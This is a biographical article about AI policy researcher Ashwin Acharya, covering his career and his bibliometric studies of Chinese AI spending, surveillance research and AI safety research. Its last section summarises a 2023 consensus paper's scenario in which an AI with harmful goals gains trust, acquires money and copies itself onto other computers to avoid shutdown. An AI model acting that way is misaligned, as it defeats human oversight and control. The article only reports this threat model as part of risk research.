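# Ashwin Acharya: Career and Research in AI Policy

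## Education and early posts at Georgetown and Oxford

Ashwin Acharya is an American-trained researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. He studied physics as an undergraduate, and since the late 2010s he has worked at policy institutes in the United States and at the University of Oxford. His early work measured public spending on AI and the spread of AI research between countries. His later work deals with the policy problems that very capable AI systems raise. *Ashwin Acharya*, the author's note to an August 2025 article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes him as an "AI policy researcher" who has worked with RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It names no current employer.

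Acharya works in AI governance, the study and making of the rules, institutions and practices that shape how people develop and use AI. Much of his work has concerned research and development (R&D), which produces new knowledge and turns it into usable things. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) follow the usual division of R&D into basic research (for understanding, without a particular use in mind), applied research (aimed at a practical problem) and experimental development (which turns findings into new products or processes).

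He has also done bibliometric analysis, which measures research activity by counting and classifying publications and their citations. Preparing the data is harder than counting. Analysts must merge several publication databases, remove duplicates, match variant names for the same university or company, and decide which papers are about AI. In a report on its first three years, CSET described doing this with six source datasets in several languages and a classifier, a program that sorts papers by subject. Its Map of Science, which it opened to the public in October 2021, then groups the papers into clusters based on their citations of one another. An analyst can select the clusters on a topic such as surveillance and compare countries' shares of them, though any error in the earlier steps will affect those shares.

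### Education

The best-supported fact in Acharya's biography is his B.A. in physics from the University of Chicago. Three sources list it in slightly different words: CSET's *Ashwin Acharya*, an undated staff page; Rethink Priorities (2022), a research organisation's introduction to that year's new staff; and The Org's *Ashwin Acharya*, a profile on a website that lists companies' staff. None gives a graduation year. All three may draw on a biography that Acharya supplied himself, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

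It is less certain that Acharya completed a master's degree. In the summer of 2020 he was finishing a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and, according to FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, was about to study part-time for a master's in Security Studies at Georgetown. Two years later Rethink Priorities still described him as a master's student in that programme. CSET calls him a "master's candidate". Only The Org lists him as having the degree, and it gives no date.

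These statements need not conflict, since a part-time student who began in 2020 could well have been enrolled in 2022 and graduated later. CSET's biography is weak evidence that he never finished, because it says he "was" a research analyst but "is" a master's candidate. Presumably somebody updated the opening when he left and did not change the rest. The Org's profile, the only source for the completed degree, is unsigned and undated. It is safe to say that he entered the programme, and he probably completed it.

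### The summer of 2019 at CSET

CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It started in January 2019 and launched publicly the next month with a founding grant of $55 million. CSET set out to produce research that influences policy and to prepare its own staff for careers in policymaking. In its first three years it employed 95 staff and 78 students, and it credited some of the students as co-authors of published reports.

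Acharya first worked at CSET as a summer research associate. CSET's biography of him doesn't give the year, but it must have been 2019, because the centre did not exist in the summer of 2018 and the study of Chinese government funding that he co-wrote in the post appeared in December 2019. CSET was about six months old when he arrived, and it published its first papers that September. He had probably left by December, since the study lists his co-author, Zachary Arnold, and another colleague, Igor Mikolic-Torreira, as contacts for suggestions but gives no address for him.

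### Research scholar at Oxford

Biographies of Acharya name his second known employer differently. CSET says he was a research scholar at Oxford, where he worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Rethink Priorities says he was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. These descriptions can both be right, because the Centre was part of the Institute at the time.

FHI was a research group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study "big-picture questions" for human civilisation, including the risk of human extinction. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, writes that Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program. It grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to escape the restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy and became an independent organisation,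 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Acharya left Oxford in 2020, when the governance team was still part of FHI. FHI's notice of his departure confirms that it was his host, but CSET's phrase is the only evidence of his link with the governance team.

The post was part of FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018 under Owen Cotton-Barratt. According to Sandberg, applicants for ordinary jobs at the institute had often seemed too absorbed in narrow topics, and the programme was meant to develop young researchers with wider interests. The programme's project manager wrote in an August 2020 forum post, *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, that it selected 9 people from about 150 applications for its first intake and 10 from about 250 for its second.

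*Research Scholars Programme*, FHI's description for later applicants, describes a salaried two-year contract under which scholars spent most of their time on projects of their own choosing. They could join six-week project cycles under a supervisor up to four times a year, and in the second year they took on a larger project of three to six months. An adviser met each scholar every fortnight, and an advisory board chosen by the scholar reviewed their work each quarter. The common theme was "macrostrategy", FHI's word for working out which present actions matter most for the long-term future, but scholars did not have to research that subject, or do research at all. Some advised governments, and others ran summer schools. When the project manager surveyed scholars in 2020, several said that the freedom was both the best and the hardest part of the job, and one wrote that they had underestimated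 how difficult it was to be their own manager.

Little is known about what Acharya did with this freedom. The project manager wrote that most scholars leaned towards academic work and a few towards policy, and Acharya's link with the governance team suggests he was closer to the second group. FHI's selection of publications by its scholars includes nothing by him, though FHI says the list is intentionally incomplete.

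His start date at Oxford is also unclear, which leaves open whether his summer at CSET fell during that post. The first scholars began in October 2018 on two-year contracts, and FHI's notice covers ten people leaving in the autumn of 2020. If Acharya was one of the first nine, his summer in Washington fell in the middle of his Oxford contract. The programme allowed this: FHI was "very happy for people to make extended visits away from Oxford" and lists CSET among the places scholars visited. FHI also mentions that a scholar was invited onto the ChinaTalk podcast, and Acharya appeared on it with Arnold to discuss their work at CSET.

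Acharya might instead have joined after his summer at CSET and stayed for about a year. Ten people left but only nine had started in 2018, so at least one of the ten was not in that first group. FHI also let scholars leave part-way through for other jobs. CSET's biography, which puts Oxford "most recently" and the summer post "previously", reads more naturally if he joined after that summer. The first account is still more likely given the numbers, but not by enough to state a starting date.

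### Research analyst at CSET, from 2020

FHI's notice lists Acharya as starting in September as a research analyst at the "Centre for the Study of Emerging Technology", a mistake for CSET, whose own biography of him confirms the job. The notice gives no year, but it must have been 2020, because the project manager wrote in August 2020 that the first group would finish that autumn.

CSET says he worked on R&D policy and bibliometric analysis there. Rethink Priorities similarly describes the job as studying "the international distribution of AI research". He took his master's course while working at the centre, which was a common arrangement. Tina Huang, whom CSET profiles in its three-year report, also worked there as a research analyst while taking the Georgetown degree in Security Studies.

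Acharya moved from FHI in Oxford to CSET in Washington, which had a funder in common, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Sandberg calls it FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and CSET thanks it among its supporters. FHI gave its scholars freedom to explore, while CSET produced briefings for officials. The shared funding does not show who paid for Acharya's own posts.

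The analyst post had ended by the time he joined Rethink Priorities in 2022, so it lasted about two years at most. The table below relies partly on author affiliations for his later jobs. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists him at IAPS in October 2023. The version published in the journal *Science* in May 2024 lists him at RAND, the American policy research organisation.

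| Post | Organisation | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer research associate | CSET | Summer 2019 (worked out from CSET's founding and his first report) | CSET |
| Research scholar | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Start date not found; left 2020 | FHI |
| Research analyst | CSET | From September 2020; exact end date not found | FHI; CSET |
| Researcher, AI Governance and Strategy team | Rethink Priorities | From 2022; end date not found | Rethink Priorities |
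| Researcher II | IAPS | In post October 2023; start and end dates not found | The Org; Bengio and colleagues |
| Technology and Security Policy Fellow | RAND | In post May 2024; start and end dates not found | The Org; Bengio and colleagues |
| Adviser | Civic AI Security Program | By May 2024; start and end dates not found | Bengio and colleagues |

### Staff biographies as evidence

Most of the table comes from short biographies that employers wrote to introduce their staff. These are good evidence for a person's title, employer and field, especially when the employer is describing its own post, but they are less reliable about posts at other organisations. FHI got CSET's name wrong, and CSET mentioned the governance team at Oxford but not the institute that housed it. For each early post, the table therefore relies where possible on information from the organisation that employed Acharya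 or the one he was just leaving.

The most obvious gap is the lack of dates in CSET's biography. Its "most recently" refers to when he joined as an analyst, so a reader who takes it as current will wrongly place him in Oxford.

The biographies also do not say why Acharya left FHI in 2020. Sandberg reports that the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from that year, and blames the freeze for the eventual loss of many junior researchers. But if Acharya started in 2018, his contract was running out anyway. He was also moving to a centre where people already knew him, and to a degree course at the same university. Any of these could have been his reason for leaving.

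Acharya's contributions to joint work also can't be separated from those of his co-authors. CSET says he "co-authored" the study of Chinese funding, which lists two names without specifying who did which part. It would be a mistake to credit him alone with the method, or to treat him as a summer assistant who was named only as a courtesy. Contributions are even harder to separate on papers with more authors, such as the one by Bengio and colleagues, where he is one of 24.

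## Measuring Chinese AI spending and research output at CSET

When Acharya first joined CSET, some American commentators believed that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. They usually cited a July 2018 speech by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, who put China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017 and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not mention research or government money, and her method is not public, but commentators compared her figure with the US government's research budget.

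Acharya and Arnold tested the claim in their December 2019 study and concluded that the Chinese government probably spent "a few billion dollars" on AI R&D in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but moderate to high confidence that spending was not in the tens of billions. They also thought China's government was probably not far outspending the US government, which planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI R&D and about $4 billion on military AI R&D in fiscal year 2020.

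### How the 2018 estimate works

Chinese budget documents rarely list AI spending separately, so Acharya and Arnold started with the Ministry of Finance's totals for broad kinds of research. For each kind, they found a programme whose projects they could read about, worked out what share of it went to AI, and multiplied the ministry's total by that share.

Total spending on basic research was 64.9 billion RMB. The sample programme was the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. A keyword search of a grants database found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the foundation's grant money. In the foundation's own accounts for its main programme, the share was 1.2 per cent for "AI", or 3.2 per cent with "automation" added. The final estimate was 1 to 3 per cent.

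Spending on applied research and experimental development came to 371.8 billion RMB. To estimate AI's share, the authors sampled the National Key R&D Programs, which invite proposals on practical problems. They reviewed 40 funding calls containing 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 passed a strict test, which required a description to mention AI, intelligent systems or a specific AI method, and 85 passed a looser test that also accepted words such as "smart", "robot" and "autonomous". The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so the authors split each programme's money equally among them. This put AI's share at 3 per cent under the strict test and 13 per cent under the looser one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 per cent because many of the extra projects involved robots or "smart" infrastructure, where much of the money would go on hardware.

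The estimate for defence was mostly guesswork. The ministry's itemised lines did not account for 308.8 billion RMB of science and technology spending. Following earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold supposed that this money could be military and that about 60 per cent of it went to R&D, or roughly 185 billion RMB. They had no evidence that the army favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did, so they assumed that AI received 1 to 10 per cent of that R&D spending.

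| Component | Total, billion RMB | AI share | AI R&D, US dollars | Authors' certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | $90–290 million | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| All civilian | 436.7 | | $1.7–5.7 billion | |
| Defence | about 185 | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| All public AI R&D | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

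The authors warn that the component figures "should not be cited on their own" and that even the combined total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Testing the estimate

Applied research and development supplies about 95 per cent of the civilian total, so the civilian estimate depends almost entirely on those 594 sub-projects. The calls for them offered 13.6 billion RMB, less than 4 per cent of the spending to which the authors applied the result. The calls also date from October 2018 to August 2019, so much of the money can't have been spent in 2018. If AI receives a larger share of funding in the Key Programs than in the rest of Chinese research, the estimate is too high.

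The defence range has a different problem, because its lower end is not really a minimum. It assumes that AI received only 1 per cent of military R&D, but it still treats all the unexplained money as military, which the authors themselves consider highly unlikely. (A footnote also divides the 308.8 billion RMB into 88 billion of central and 300 billion of local spending, which is too much by about 80 billion. The slip does not affect the result.)

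Even so, the claim that Acharya and Arnold were testing does not hold. The ministry's three R&D categories came to about $63 billion in 2018. Spending even $20 billion on AI would have taken nearly a third of that, but AI's share was only 13 per cent under the broad definition, which included a good deal of robotics.

A second study, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), gave a still lower estimate. The researchers worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They identified $138 million in Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that could fairly be compared with American federal spending. Their figure for the science foundation, 1.0 per cent, matched the bottom of CSET's range. For the Key Programs, they got 0.7 per cent, compared with CSET's 3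 to 13 per cent.

Most of that gap comes from different definitions of AI. Colvin and colleagues adapted the categories of the US government's budget estimate and excluded projects that belonged mainly to one of ten neighbouring categories, such as robotics. Acharya and Arnold counted projects whose descriptions contained certain keywords. With Colvin's stricter percentages, their calculation would give about $0.5 billion of civilian AI R&D instead of $1.7 to $5.7 billion.

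Colvin and colleagues refused to do that multiplication. They pointed out that the two best-documented programmes cover only about a tenth of China's civilian R&D, and that both teams had looked where they already knew there was AI. They regarded their $138 million as a lower bound for a few programmes and thought nobody could credibly estimate the national total. This is a fair objection to "a few billion", but it does not support estimates in the tens of billions. The two studies were not wholly independent, since Colvin had commented on a draft of CSET's.

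### State-backed investment funds

Some of the largest spending figures in circulation came from "guidance funds", a kind of state-backed venture capital. A central or local government puts in some money, raises much more from companies and private investors, and buys stakes in businesses. Acharya and Arnold left the funds out of their R&D total because companies may spend little of the investment on research. They argued that a fair comparison that included the funds would also have to count private investment in American AI companies.

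They estimated the funds' size in an appendix, which listed 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds had raised at most a third of what they announced, so these 48 would have raised at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of their capital each year, an unusually fast rate, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. If 5 to 20 per cent of that went to AI, the total would be $2 to $8 billion. Colvin and colleagues estimated an upper bound of $6 billion for such funds.

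Acharya and Arnold also doubted that the money was well spent. Fund managers had reasons to prefer safe investments, and capital often went to established companies or industrial parks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, later judged that state-directed funds were proving effective at supporting promising AI firms (ITIF 2024). Both assessments could be right, since the funds could waste much of their money and still support some successful firms.

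No comparable estimate of China's public AI R&D seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. Beijing still uses guidance funds, which the 2019 study left out. In March 2025 it announced a national guidance fund for "hard" technology, including semiconductors and AI applications, according to *National security, competition, and risk reduction*, an interview with staff of the Institute for Security and Technology. The 2018 figure is therefore a poor guide to Chinese state support for AI today.

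### Reception and the ChinaTalk interview

The study got attention because it contradicted an argument then popular in Washington. That November, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel, had declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States. In December, the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* pointed out that a lower figure would undercut part of the case for more American spending.

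The newspaper included the authors' caveats, but wrote that China had probably not been dramatically outspending the US government since unveiling its national AI plan in 2017, although the estimate covers only 2018. *MIT Technology Review* also reported the study. In the passage that CSET reproduces, the magazine said the authors had "high confidence" that earlier claims were far too large, slightly more than the "moderate to high" confidence they had expressed.

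Schneider interviewed Acharya and Arnold in late February 2020 about Chinese spending and the American AI workforce in *AI Basic Research in China and the U.S*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. Metacast's podcast listing, *AI Basic Research in China and the US* (2020), dates the 29-minute episode to 22 May. CSET highlighted a remark that AI differs from other technologies that matter for security because "the private sector is in the driver's seat". CSET does not identify the speaker, so the remark can't safely be credited to Acharya, but it does point to a limit of the 2019 study. If companies lead the field, a count of government money misses much of what decides who is ahead.

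### Superconductors and surveillance

In his second post at CSET, Acharya moved from studying government spending to studying published research. The first of four short studies, or briefs, was *Superconductor Electronics Research* (Elmgren, Acharya and Hunt, 2021). Superconductors carry current without resistance, so processors made from them could use far less energy than ordinary chips. The brief explains who did what, which is rare for a joint paper. Karson Elmgren concentrated on research and writing, while Acharya and Will Hunt developed the method and helped with both.

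To define the field without asking CSET's own staff to choose the papers, the authors started with the 314 papers on superconductor electronics that an industry roadmap cited, and found 242 of them in CSET's Map of Science. Half of those were in two clusters, so they treated those clusters as the field. Researchers in the United States or Japan contributed to 75 per cent of the clusters' papers from 2000 to 2020. The American share was 49 per cent from 2018 to 2020, compared with an average of 34 per cent over the whole period.

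Elmgren and colleagues noticed that this rise coincided with a US intelligence research programme that ran from 2014 to 2019, and suggested that one such programme might give a country an advantage. The evidence for that is thin, because the field produces only around 100 papers a year and the database had funding information for 35 per cent of them. The ranking of countries also depends on which clusters are included. When a third, less relevant cluster is added, Russia overtakes Japan in the last three years.

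In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) examined how much research in computer vision (AI that interprets images) concerns surveillance. They used a language model to identify the problems addressed in English-language papers from 2015 to 2019, and selected six: face recognition, action recognition, emotion recognition, re-identifying a person across cameras, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition.

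About 14,000 of 260,000 computer vision papers, or 5.5 per cent, dealt with one of these. China's share of them grew from 36 per cent in 2015 to 42 per cent in 2019. Surveillance made up 6 per cent of China's computer vision papers in 2019, compared with 4 per cent in the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8 per cent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China published so much on surveillance mainly because it published so much on computer vision. (One sentence in the brief gives the opposite explanation, but the brief's figures contradict it.) China did stand out in the fastest-growing topics, publishing 56 per cent of all papers on re-identifying people.

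The trade news site ID Tech went too far in reading the figures as a sign of China's "commitment to AI surveillance", because face recognition has other uses, such as tagging holiday photographs. Acharya and colleagues cautioned that paper counts can't establish what a state is able to do, which also depends on cameras, data and law. Their data left out Chinese-language papers, which would have raised China's share, as well as classified and unpublished company research.

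The brief divides credit for an international paper among the countries involved, and by that count China produced 4.2 times as many surveillance papers as the United States. An appendix instead gives each country full credit, which lowers the ratio to 3.3.

### American and Chinese shares of the best AI research

By 2022 China was known to publish a great many AI papers, but many people doubted their quality. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, which CSET's *January Research Roundup* (2022) credits to Acharya and Brian Dunn, used two measures of quality: inclusion in the most-cited 5 per cent of AI publications and publication at 13 top AI conferences. The data included preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, because private AI laboratories often report their results that way.

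By 2019 China had caught up with the United States on citations but was still well behind at the conferences. According to CSET's summary of the brief, Chinese researchers produced half as many of the most-cited papers as Americans in 2010 and drew level in 2019. At the conferences, China's share rose from 13 to 31 per cent, while the American share fell only from 55 to 51.

Citation counts may somewhat overstate the strength of China's research. Only 35 per cent of the citations to its top papers came from abroad, and China's huge and growing research community can supply many citations to the country's own work. But foreign citations of these papers also rose steadily. China's top work was concentrated in general computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry, while American work was prominent in new deep-learning methods and in AI ethics and safety.

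Joint American and Chinese papers made up 24 per cent of each country's highly cited output in 2019, so it is slightly odd to describe the data as a contest between the two countries.

CSET later repeated the analysis in *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, using a trained classifier to find AI papers and counting the top 10 per cent by citations instead of the top 5. It found that China passed the United States in 2016, earlier than the first analysis had suggested. In 2021, joint US-Chinese papers made up 28 per cent of American highly cited papers and about 17 per cent of Chinese ones, which implies that China had about 1.6 times as many as the United States. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, which uses a different database, OpenAlex, also shows China ahead by 2022.

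Narrower comparisons vary more between studies. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found the United States ahead in highly cited work on both machine learning and language processing. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. The two organisations used different databases, methods of finding relevant papers and rules for sharing credit.

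In 2024, ITIF still maintained that Chinese AI papers had less impact and drew fewer citations than American ones. That is compatible with Acharya and Dunn's result if ITIF meant the typical paper, because a country can publish many excellent papers and even more weak ones. Their main point, that China had caught up in the number of highly cited papers by the end of the 2010s, has held up well. It does not follow that China led in AI, since company laboratories may never publish their most important work.

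### How much research is about AI safety?

Acharya's last CSET brief dealt with a smaller field. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for technical work on preventing unintended behaviour in AI systems. Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy. They chose three areas:

- **Robustness** research deals with systems that usually work but fail in some circumstances, for example when somebody alters an image slightly to deceive them.
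- **Interpretability** research tries to make sense of the millions or billions of numbers inside a model.
- **Reward learning** research has a system learn what its goal should be, often from people, where a programmer would otherwise have to specify it.

The authors used keywords to find promising clusters in the Map of Science, because a simple keyword search would have missed safety papers that used other words and caught many irrelevant ones. They kept clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, which left 42. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and cut the list to 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped clusters in which less than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

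Clusters made up mostly of AI papers held over 1.9 million papers in all, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might account for less than 1 per cent of AI research. The raw ratio is 0.8 per cent. But not every paper in the eight clusters is about safety, and if each cluster counts only for its estimated relevant share, about 12,700 papers remain, or 0.7 per cent. (For one reward-learning cluster the brief gives that share as 81 per cent in the main text and 56 per cent in an appendix, which makes little difference to the total.)

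The estimate could also be too low, because safety papers scattered through other clusters are not counted. The authors mention that work on reward learning might sit in a general reinforcement learning cluster. They also left "distributional shift", a standard term in robustness research, out of their keywords because people use it in many other areas. "Less than 1 per cent" is a reasonable reading of their data, but it covers three areas of safety and would rise with a broader definition.

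Robustness was the clearest category. Work on inputs designed to make a model fail dominated it and made up almost all of its largest cluster, which had 4,406 papers. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that topic had drawn people away from related problems. Reward learning fitted the idea of safety least well. Much of it concerned robots that copy human demonstrations, and they admitted that including this work was a borderline decision.

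All three areas grew quickly in the late 2010s, and the United States led in each. China grew fast in robustness but lagged in interpretability, where the European Union came a close second. The authors suggested, but did not test, that the European Union's strong showing might be due to its privacy law, which seemed to entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions.

*The state of global AI safety research*, published later by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. These were still a tiny part of AI research, and American institutions led in producing them. The difference between this estimate and the earlier 15,000 does not measure growth, because ETO counted individual articles and its notable clusters covered subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Toner and Acharya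 had not set out to find.

Acharya probably left CSET around the start of 2022. The January 2022 surveillance brief describes him as a CSET analyst, and the February safety brief describes him as a former analyst. That May, he summarized the safety brief for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Acharya, 2022), which lists his employer as Rethink Priorities.

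## Rethink Priorities' AI governance team and the founding of IAPS

Acharya joined Rethink Priorities (RP) in 2022. RP is a think tank that Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018 to advise foundations and other organisations on how to do the most good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to compare ways of helping others. RP works on a much wider range of subjects than CSET. In 2023 it spent about $11.4 million, including 29 per cent on animal welfare, 23 per cent on AI and 16 per cent on global health.

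Rethink Priorities expected to hire 32 people in 2022 and to end the year with 58 permanent staff. Acharya was one of four new recruits to its AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team. The others were Shaun Ee, a former coordinator of cyber policy for Singapore's government; Amanda El-Dakhakhni, a lawyer who had worked in the Obama White House and advised technology companies; and Erich Grunewald, a programmer. Of the four, only Acharya came from a job studying AI research.

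The team wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophes from advanced AI. It did research that led to concrete recommendations, and it tried to help people in AI governance coordinate and recruit. By June 2023 it had 11 staff, nine of whom worked in four small workstreams.

| Workstream | Staff | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Onni Aarne, Erich Grunewald | US export controls on AI chips, and other ways to govern AI through the computing power it needs |
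| China | Oliver Guest | AI developments in China, and relations with the West over AI |
| Lab governance | Zoe Williams, Shaun Ee, Joe O'Brien | Safety measures that leading AI companies could adopt |
| US regulations | Ashwin Acharya, Bill Anderson-Samways, Patrick Levermore | US policy and regulators |

### US regulation and the turn to shorter projects

Acharya's workstream planned to start by advising others rather than publishing. Its priority for the first three months was contacts at think tanks, technical organisations and government institutions who were already trying to influence American AI policy. These people had the connections and mainstream credibility that a new team lacked. It hoped to go on to build its own expertise, deal directly with regulators and help shape long-term AI policy strategy.

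In a related project, Abi Olvera, a contractor, was building a database of policies that the US government could adopt in the near or medium term, with notes on their likely effects and feasibility. Michael Aird, one of the team's two leaders, said on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, 2023) that it seemed odd that nobody had written down all the options before. He thought the field was too small for anyone to have got round to it.

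The team's interest in domestic regulation was new, as it had previously thought more about national security policy and AI companies. But during 2023, government and public concern about AI grew faster than the team had expected, and laws that would really reduce large-scale risks began to look achievable. The team moved some of its effort from companies to governments, and from broad strategic questions to work that officials could use immediately. It also became somewhat more willing to argue for particular proposals, though it still planned to spend more time working out which were best.

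The team turned to shorter projects partly because long ones were going out of date before they were finished. Staff were to split large reports into several small ones and generally work on one major project at a time. The changes were modest, and the team thought it might reverse some of them. Most of the workstreams had existed only since the second quarter of 2023.

This was a sensible way to influence policy in a busy year, but outsiders can't easily assess Acharya's work because much of what the team did was private. Across RP, slightly more than half of the research was not public, because clients wanted confidentiality or because nobody had time to prepare it for publication.

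### The 2022 conference

In 2022 Acharya and Alex Lintz, an affiliate of the team, ran a conference for people working on strategy and policy for existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. They also ran smaller events with similar aims, and by June 2023 they were organising more for that year.

Aird told Hear This Idea that the team's conference was something like a retreat or summit for researchers and practitioners. One subject was "theories of victory", or accounts of how the world might bring the risks of advanced AI under control. Another was "intermediate goals", narrower aims that might help, such as better monitoring of large computing clusters or more government spending on security features in AI chips.

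Organising such an event was close to the team's main purpose. In a field so small that nobody has listed its policy options, getting members to compare plans may be as useful as writing another report.

### Acharya's rank

Rethink Priorities hired Acharya as a "Researcher", a grade above research assistant and associate researcher but below senior researcher. He had the most senior title in his workstream, since Anderson-Samways was an associate researcher and Levermore a research assistant.

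Acharya also seems to have led RP's US regulations work. He was a mentor for the ERA Fellowship in 2023, and his biography on its *2024 Mentors* page, which also lists the previous year's mentors, describes him as "leading their US regulations work" at RP. He may well have written the biography himself, but the description fits the job titles.

Aird and El-Dakhakhni, not Acharya, co-led the whole team in 2023, according to Hear This Idea. They and the nine people in the workstreams made up the team's 11 staff.

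A leadership post did open up after the team became IAPS. According to IAPS's *Michael Aird*, a staff biography, Aird was a co-director of the institute until November 2023. But no source names Acharya as his replacement, and by the following May Acharya was at RAND. (Aird went there too, and both men held the title of Technology and Security Policy Fellow.)

The Org lists Acharya's title at IAPS as "Researcher II". The numeral probably marks a step within a grade, so he may have had a small promotion. Aisling Leow, for example, joined RP in 2022 as a senior researcher and is listed as a "Senior Researcher II" on a later staff page, Rethink Priorities' *Our Team*. Acharya's 2025 biography at AI Frontiers lists no leadership role at the institute.

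The record shows that Acharya led a three-person workstream, but not that he co-led the AIGS team or IAPS.

### From team to institute

The AIGS team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in the second half of 2023, but the exact launch date is uncertain. IAPS and Rethink Priorities each published an undated piece titled *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The IAPS piece mentions work planned for 2024, and the Rethink Priorities piece is a short notice of the launch. The team was still using its old name in June, and a paper dated 24 October lists IAPS as Acharya's employer, so the change probably happened between the two.

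The institute's mission was to reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI, which was essentially the AIGS team's mission too. It began with three teams:

- **AI regulation** dealt with American standards, regulations and legislation. It asked how an agency to regulate advanced AI should work, and how rules could change quickly and still be well informed.
- **Compute governance** studied the effects of US export controls and possible changes to them.
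- **International governance and China** combined the earlier work on China with research on international rules for the most capable AI systems.

The first of these evidently grew out of Acharya's workstream. Lab governance no longer had its own team, although the launch statement lists three areas and then refers to "the above four areas", which looks like a leftover from an earlier plan. Company practices were later covered by a Policy & Standards team, which worked on voluntary company commitments, standards and regulation, according to *Shaun Ee*, a biography from the Federation of American Scientists. The biography credits Ee, who came from the lab governance workstream, with the team's strategic direction.

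The regulation team planned to draw lessons from other industries, and a colleague from Acharya's old workstream later did so. IAPS's *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* reports a search of all US federal agencies for useful case studies, which considered factors such as an agency's expertise and use of risk assessment. Another IAPS paper examined the Federal Select Agent Program, a central part of American biosecurity regulation. These studies give some idea of the workstream's purpose, but they are not evidence of what Acharya himself did there.

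For the staff, the change was mostly in name. RP, an established charity, is the institute's fiscal sponsor, which means it takes legal and financial responsibility for the institute. According to IAPS's *Governance*, RP's operations department supports the institute and RP's board oversees it. RP moved its AI governance researchers under the new name because it thought this would give their work more influence. RP also studied invertebrate welfare, so a separate name presumably helped avoid confusing officials who received the team's advice on AI.

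IAPS does not accept money from for-profit organisations, including AI companies. At the start it relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2,916,898 in January 2024 and added $828,049 that April, both for salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy was also RP's largest funder and had supported FHI and CSET, where Acharya worked earlier. This does not mean that the foundation chose his topics or conclusions.

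In 2026 RP still sponsored IAPS, whose executive director was Jenny Marron, a former White House National Security Council official. IAPS announced her appointment in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. By 2026 the institute's work had also expanded to include AI in defence and standards for models that companies use internally, according to *Sambhav Maheshwari*, MATS's profile of an IAPS researcher.

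### The 2023 consensus paper

The most prominent publication from Acharya's time at IAPS is *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which he published on 24 October 2023 with 23 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The group called it a "consensus paper", but the consensus was only among its members. The later version in *Science* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them.

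Bengio and colleagues pointed out that technology companies could afford to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and that AI was already helping to write code and collect data to build better AI. They thought general-purpose systems might outperform people in many critical areas within two decades. Companies were also trying to make these systems plan and act autonomously to achieve goals, and nobody knew how to make such systems reliably respect complex human values.

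The paper then describes two ways people might lose control. An AI system with harmful goals could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto other computers to avoid being shut down. Alternatively, people might hand over control. If AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose out to rivals that don't. This second route is easier to believe because it doesn't require the AI to plot against anyone.

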